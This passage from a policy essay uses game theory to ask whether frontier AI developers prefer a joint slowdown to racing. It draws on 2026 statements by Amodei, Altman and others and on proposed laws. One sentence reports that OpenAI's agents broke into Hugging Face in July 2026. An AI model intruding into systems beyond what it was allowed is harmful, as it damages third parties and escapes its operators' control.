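One of Anthropic's new rules does restrict the private use of a finished model. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research that covers. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment. Tech Trenches reports that he wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic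 has adopted on its own.

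## Whether developers prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing

Premise 3 holds that mutual restraint is better for the developers themselves than mutual racing (R > P). Their conduct alone can't show whether this is true, because a company that races alongside its rivals behaves the same way whether it wishes they would all stop or is content to race. If the premise is false, the developers are in a deadlock, and an agreement to hold back would leave them worse off by their own standards.

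### The deadlock objection

Political scientists raised this problem about arms races during the Cold War. In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Kenneth Oye advised anyone studying a conflict to ask whether the two sides had a common interest before asking why they had failed to act on it. George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson took up the question for arms races in the same issue of *World Politics*. Some arms races persist because both governments would rather keep building weapons than have both sides stop. Treaties and inspections don't help in these cases, because the governments aren't racing out of distrust.

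AI developers might have the same preference if faster progress brings benefits everyone shares, such as new medicines. Suppose these benefits are worth 8 to each developer whenever at least one races.

| Outcome for one developer | Original payoff | With a common benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| T, races alone | 77 | 85 |
| R, both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| P, both race | 65 | 73 |
| S, holds back alone | 53 | 61 |

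The order is now T > P > R > S, which is a deadlock. A new medicine helps even a developer that held back, unlike the extra profit a company earns from its own customers, so S rises along with T and P. Mutual racing becomes better than mutual restraint once the common benefit exceeds 5, the loss from the added danger in this example. Racing alone also becomes more tempting, since it now beats mutual restraint by 15 instead of 7.

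### Why a developer might prefer the race

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but also gives a medical reason for speed. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shares this hope but opposes slowing down. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder.

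Andreessen also thinks the danger is close to zero. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, from the same year, he called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is mathematics and code rather than a living thing. Anyone who believes this has nothing to weigh against the benefits, so even a small benefit is enough to make the game a deadlock.

This reason for preferring the race could disappear if the evidence changed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes Sam Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, he called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and he later said developers might have to slow down so society could prepare.

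National rivalry is another reason developers may not prefer mutual restraint, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about the danger. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. This rivalry affects what a joint slowdown is worth to an American company, even though neither government is a player in the game between companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If only American companies stopped for six months, they might lose half or all of that lead.

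Developers may also have a financial reason to prefer mutual racing. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market's value depends on expectations about AI. If a joint slowdown lowered those expectations, every company's shares could fall even if none lost customers to another. In September OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out that each new capability can help justify a higher price or another round of funding. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed Amodei's September proposal. Nvidia isn't a frontier developer in the sense used here, but it sells chips to companies that are, so it profits from the race whoever wins.

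Mark Zuckerberg's objection was milder. According to ETV Bharat, he implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and he cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model. Someone who thinks each company can delay its own models when necessary may accept that the danger is real but still see little value in a joint limit.

### Whether delay costs more than the danger

The usual reply is that the world can recover from a delay but not from extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an extreme version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He calculated that if all the people who might ever live count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

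However, people who die during the delay would miss the benefits of superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counts only people alive now. In one illustration, they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. Launching it at once would then be better for them than never launching it, unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 97 percent.

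That comparison is between having the capability now and never having it, whereas a joint slowdown would delay it somewhat. When Bostrom allows for safety improving over time, he concludes that, under many assumptions, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

The economist Charles Jones also gets a divided result in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use the AI for about 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster as people grow richer, society should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. Jones finds that people should accept more risk if AI also lengthens their lives.

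Someone who cares about everyone could still prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but concedes that the costs of a particular slowdown might outweigh its benefits even while a significant risk remains.

A short delay is much easier to justify. About 62 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived, a six-month delay would result in about 15 million more deaths, or 0.2 percent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Amodei expects an extra year or two to "greatly reduce the risk", presumably by much more than that.

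Shareholders would need a larger reduction in risk than the public would to favor a joint delay. If a six-month delay costs them about 5 percent of the company's value, as estimated earlier, they should want it only if it lowers the chance of the company's destruction by 4 or 5 percentage points. They would therefore lose from a delay that cut extinction risk by one percentage point, even though it would be well worth it for the public.

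Including lost income would raise the public's figure, and counting the shareholders' own lives would lower theirs. But the gap is wide enough that a developer's shareholders and the public could rank the two outcomes differently, even if they agree about the danger.

### What employees and chief executives say they want

The broadest statement in favor of restraint, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from the companies' own staff. It warns that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

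By late July, 1,171 people had signed, and more signed afterwards. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several of Anthropic's founders, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Clark, another Anthropic founder, lists Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence among the other companies represented.

These signatures show less agreement than they might seem to, because the text says that the world "may need the option to buy time" but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Someone who prefers the race today could sign in case the danger grows. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi reports that people debated both when a slowdown would be prudent and whether preparing for one made sense.

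Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people "much-needed time" but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This comes close to stating premises 2 and 3 together. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate, and wanted companies to start designing them voluntarily. His remedy would help more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because in a stag hunt knowing what the others want can be enough to bring about cooperation.

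OpenAI as a company came close to endorsing the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that pacing development as models grow more capable was "in everyone's interest". If he meant to include the developers, he was claiming that mutual restraint is better for them than mutual racing (R > P).

Amodei's September essay asks for more. He wants companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and to use the time for alignment and security. He doesn't want them to halt training. His plan has three steps:

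1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders see how fast it is moving but doesn't slow it down. The second step depends on other companies and, for some kinds of coordination, on government support. The third depends on foreign states. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time while letting them keep their "commercial advantage" and the United States keep its lead.

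He was therefore describing a developer that prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, but would rather join a race than hold back alone (R > P > S). This order is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but not with deadlock.

Amodei's ranking was new, though. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. On this view, a pause in 2023 would have had drawbacks and few benefits, so the developers may have been in a deadlock then and in a different game by 2026.

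Altman quickly agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for them, or for an antitrust exemption, before starting work. Amodei was more worried about antitrust. Lawfare calls a coordinated pause perhaps the most valuable safety measure the industry could take, but also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

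Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), repeated a suggestion from July that rivals should get early access to one another's models to look for security risks before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed outside evaluators but insisted that no "handful of entities" should control AI.

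All of them could accept outside evaluators or common tests without slowing down. Their replies show wide support for the idea of a slower pace, but not what any of them would give up for it.

### How much the statements count

An executive risks little by calling for a joint slowdown when nobody is about to impose one. The call makes the company look responsible, and if the slowdown never happens, the company can blame its rivals or the government. David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives in September for similar reasons, and some readers thought the essay was marketing ahead of the share sale.

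A slowdown might also protect the companies that are already ahead. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had such a lead by September that others would struggle to catch up. If every company had to slow down by the same amount, the two leaders would stay ahead and keep their customers. Compliance costs could add to their advantage. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply certain duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that such thresholds spare them the extra burden.

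This suspicion is weaker for rules that apply only at the frontier, because they give smaller rivals time to catch up. Amodei's legislative proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would restrict Anthropic before most of its potential challengers.

Even a sincere employee doesn't speak for the company. Employees who fear for their lives or their children's may want a slower pace even if it makes their shares less valuable. Directors also have to weigh the interests of investors, lenders and customers. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by someone who missed the chance to sign in July, supports a slowdown but describes the two leading companies as driven by market competition and the need to pay off debts and justify their valuations.

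Employees have some influence over those decisions. A company that loses its best researchers over safety may fall behind, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew wide attention to the danger. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he can do more than sign a statement. His preferences are better evidence about the company's payoffs than those of a thousand employees who can't set its training schedule.

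### The test of a binding limit

A more informative test is whether a company will accept a legally enforced limit that outsiders can verify and that also binds its rivals.

| Proposal | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back while rivals race | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Join a pledge that nobody enforces | may sign, but gains by breaking it | keeps it if it trusts the others | may sign for show, but gains by breaking it |
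| Accept an enforced limit on everyone | accepts | accepts | refuses |

Only the last proposal distinguishes a deadlock from the other two games. Most of the public promises of 2026 belong in the first two rows. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, describes a similar progression in four versions. The mildest relies on voluntary pauses and public pressure, the next two on agreements between developers, and the strictest on a legal duty to test models and pause if they prove dangerous.

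The test isn't perfect. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might reject a badly written law, or one that leaves out its most dangerous rival. A company in a deadlock might praise a law it expects to fail. Specific proposals and lobbying spending are therefore better evidence of a company's preferences than general support for regulation.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was an early case. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued developers that didn't comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Musk said California should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. OpenAI's opposition doesn't prove that it preferred a race without rules, because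 the bill set no limit on the speed of development and OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead of state ones.

People in the industry later spent money on both sides of the debate over regulation. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million that supports candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These donations are stronger evidence than a post on social media, and they suggest that the players don't all want the same thing. But Brockman gave his own money, and a donor can oppose strict state laws while wanting a national one.

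Anthropic's requests became more specific during 2026. In June the company proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish regular reports on their risks and engage independent evaluators (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). That month Amodei called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A company whose models passed the tests could meet all these requirements and still race.

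The five principles that Amodei published on November 30 would directly limit how fast companies can develop AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. Companies would have to observe a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and they would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

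Parekh thinks this was the first time the head of a frontier laboratory had called for a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. The waiting period would slow Anthropic, which relies heavily on Claude to write its code, although it could keep using its older models. Compliance would also be hard to verify. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that auditors enforcing a limit on risk would need to recognize when staff were using AI to automate research. A waiting period that exempts safety work would raise the same problem.

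Stanton reports that Amodei argued the rules have to bind every company, because a single defector could endanger the public even if most of the others were careful. His condition was that the United States tighten its controls on chip exports, stop China from using data centers remotely and protect American companies' models from theft. If he means what he says, Anthropic prefers a limit on American developers, combined with measures that keep China behind, to mutual racing.

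OpenAI has been less specific. In September it called for common national and international standards, but its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also lists building an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first goal. The employees' statement in July had warned about this kind of progress, though OpenAI also wants to use the automated researcher for alignment.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and they proposed limits on superintelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control, and wants every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

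Taken literally, the statement expresses a strong preference for restraint over a race that ends in loss of control. It doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the race had a 5 percent chance of ending that way, which is closer to the choice developers think they face. OpenAI would tie its limits to capability thresholds, but Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea".

OpenAI took one step that would make a limit easier to enforce when it decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although rivals could learn from the figures. It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. A company that preferred mutual racing to mutual restraint would have little reason to want such information to support a joint limit, though any company might want to know how far its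 rivals had progressed.

According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's proposal is more detailed and has clearer limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. On this evidence, premise 3 has the most support for Anthropic and some for OpenAI, with little evidence either way for the rest.

The answer also depends on how strict the limit is. A developer can prefer a slower race to a fast one but still prefer a fast race to stopping. In June Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios, but Amodei opposes an actual stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence that would bind every company in the country. Amodei's position implies that he would rather continue than accept such a ban now.

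By early December 2026, Congress had not made any company choose. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. As long as companies expect a veto, they risk little by supporting a strict law. Their positions on particular clauses will be better evidence of what they prefer once a bill could become law.

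### When a limit has to override the developers

The same companies can be in a deadlock from their shareholders' point of view and in a prisoner's dilemma from the public's. In the altered table, mutual racing (P) is worth 73 to each developer and mutual restraint (R) is worth 70. Suppose racing also endangers other people, and counting that danger would lower each developer's payoff by another 10 in every outcome where anyone races. T would fall to 75, P to 63 and S to 51, while R would stay at 70. Developers that cared this much about the public would want a joint limit, which they would oppose if they served only their shareholders.

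Developers may also disagree about which outcome is better. Suppose one ranks mutual restraint above mutual racing, 70 to 65, as in the original table, and another prefers mutual racing, 73 to 70. If the payoffs are in money, a joint pause gains the first company 5 and costs the second 3, so the first could pay the second 4 to accept it. Both would be better off, but antitrust authorities exist in part to stop companies from paying competitors not to compete. Without the payment, the second company has no reason to agree, and the first can get a joint pause only through a law that overrides the second's wishes.

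Developers' preferences also affect how long a law restraining them lasts. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would like an exemption for itself but would rather keep the law for everyone than see it repealed. In a deadlock, they would all gain from repeal, so they have a common reason to lobby against the law for as long as it exists.

Support for such a law would have to come from people outside the companies. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had shown in the midterm elections that they were "unhappy about AI". Their case for a limit doesn't depend on whether developers want one.
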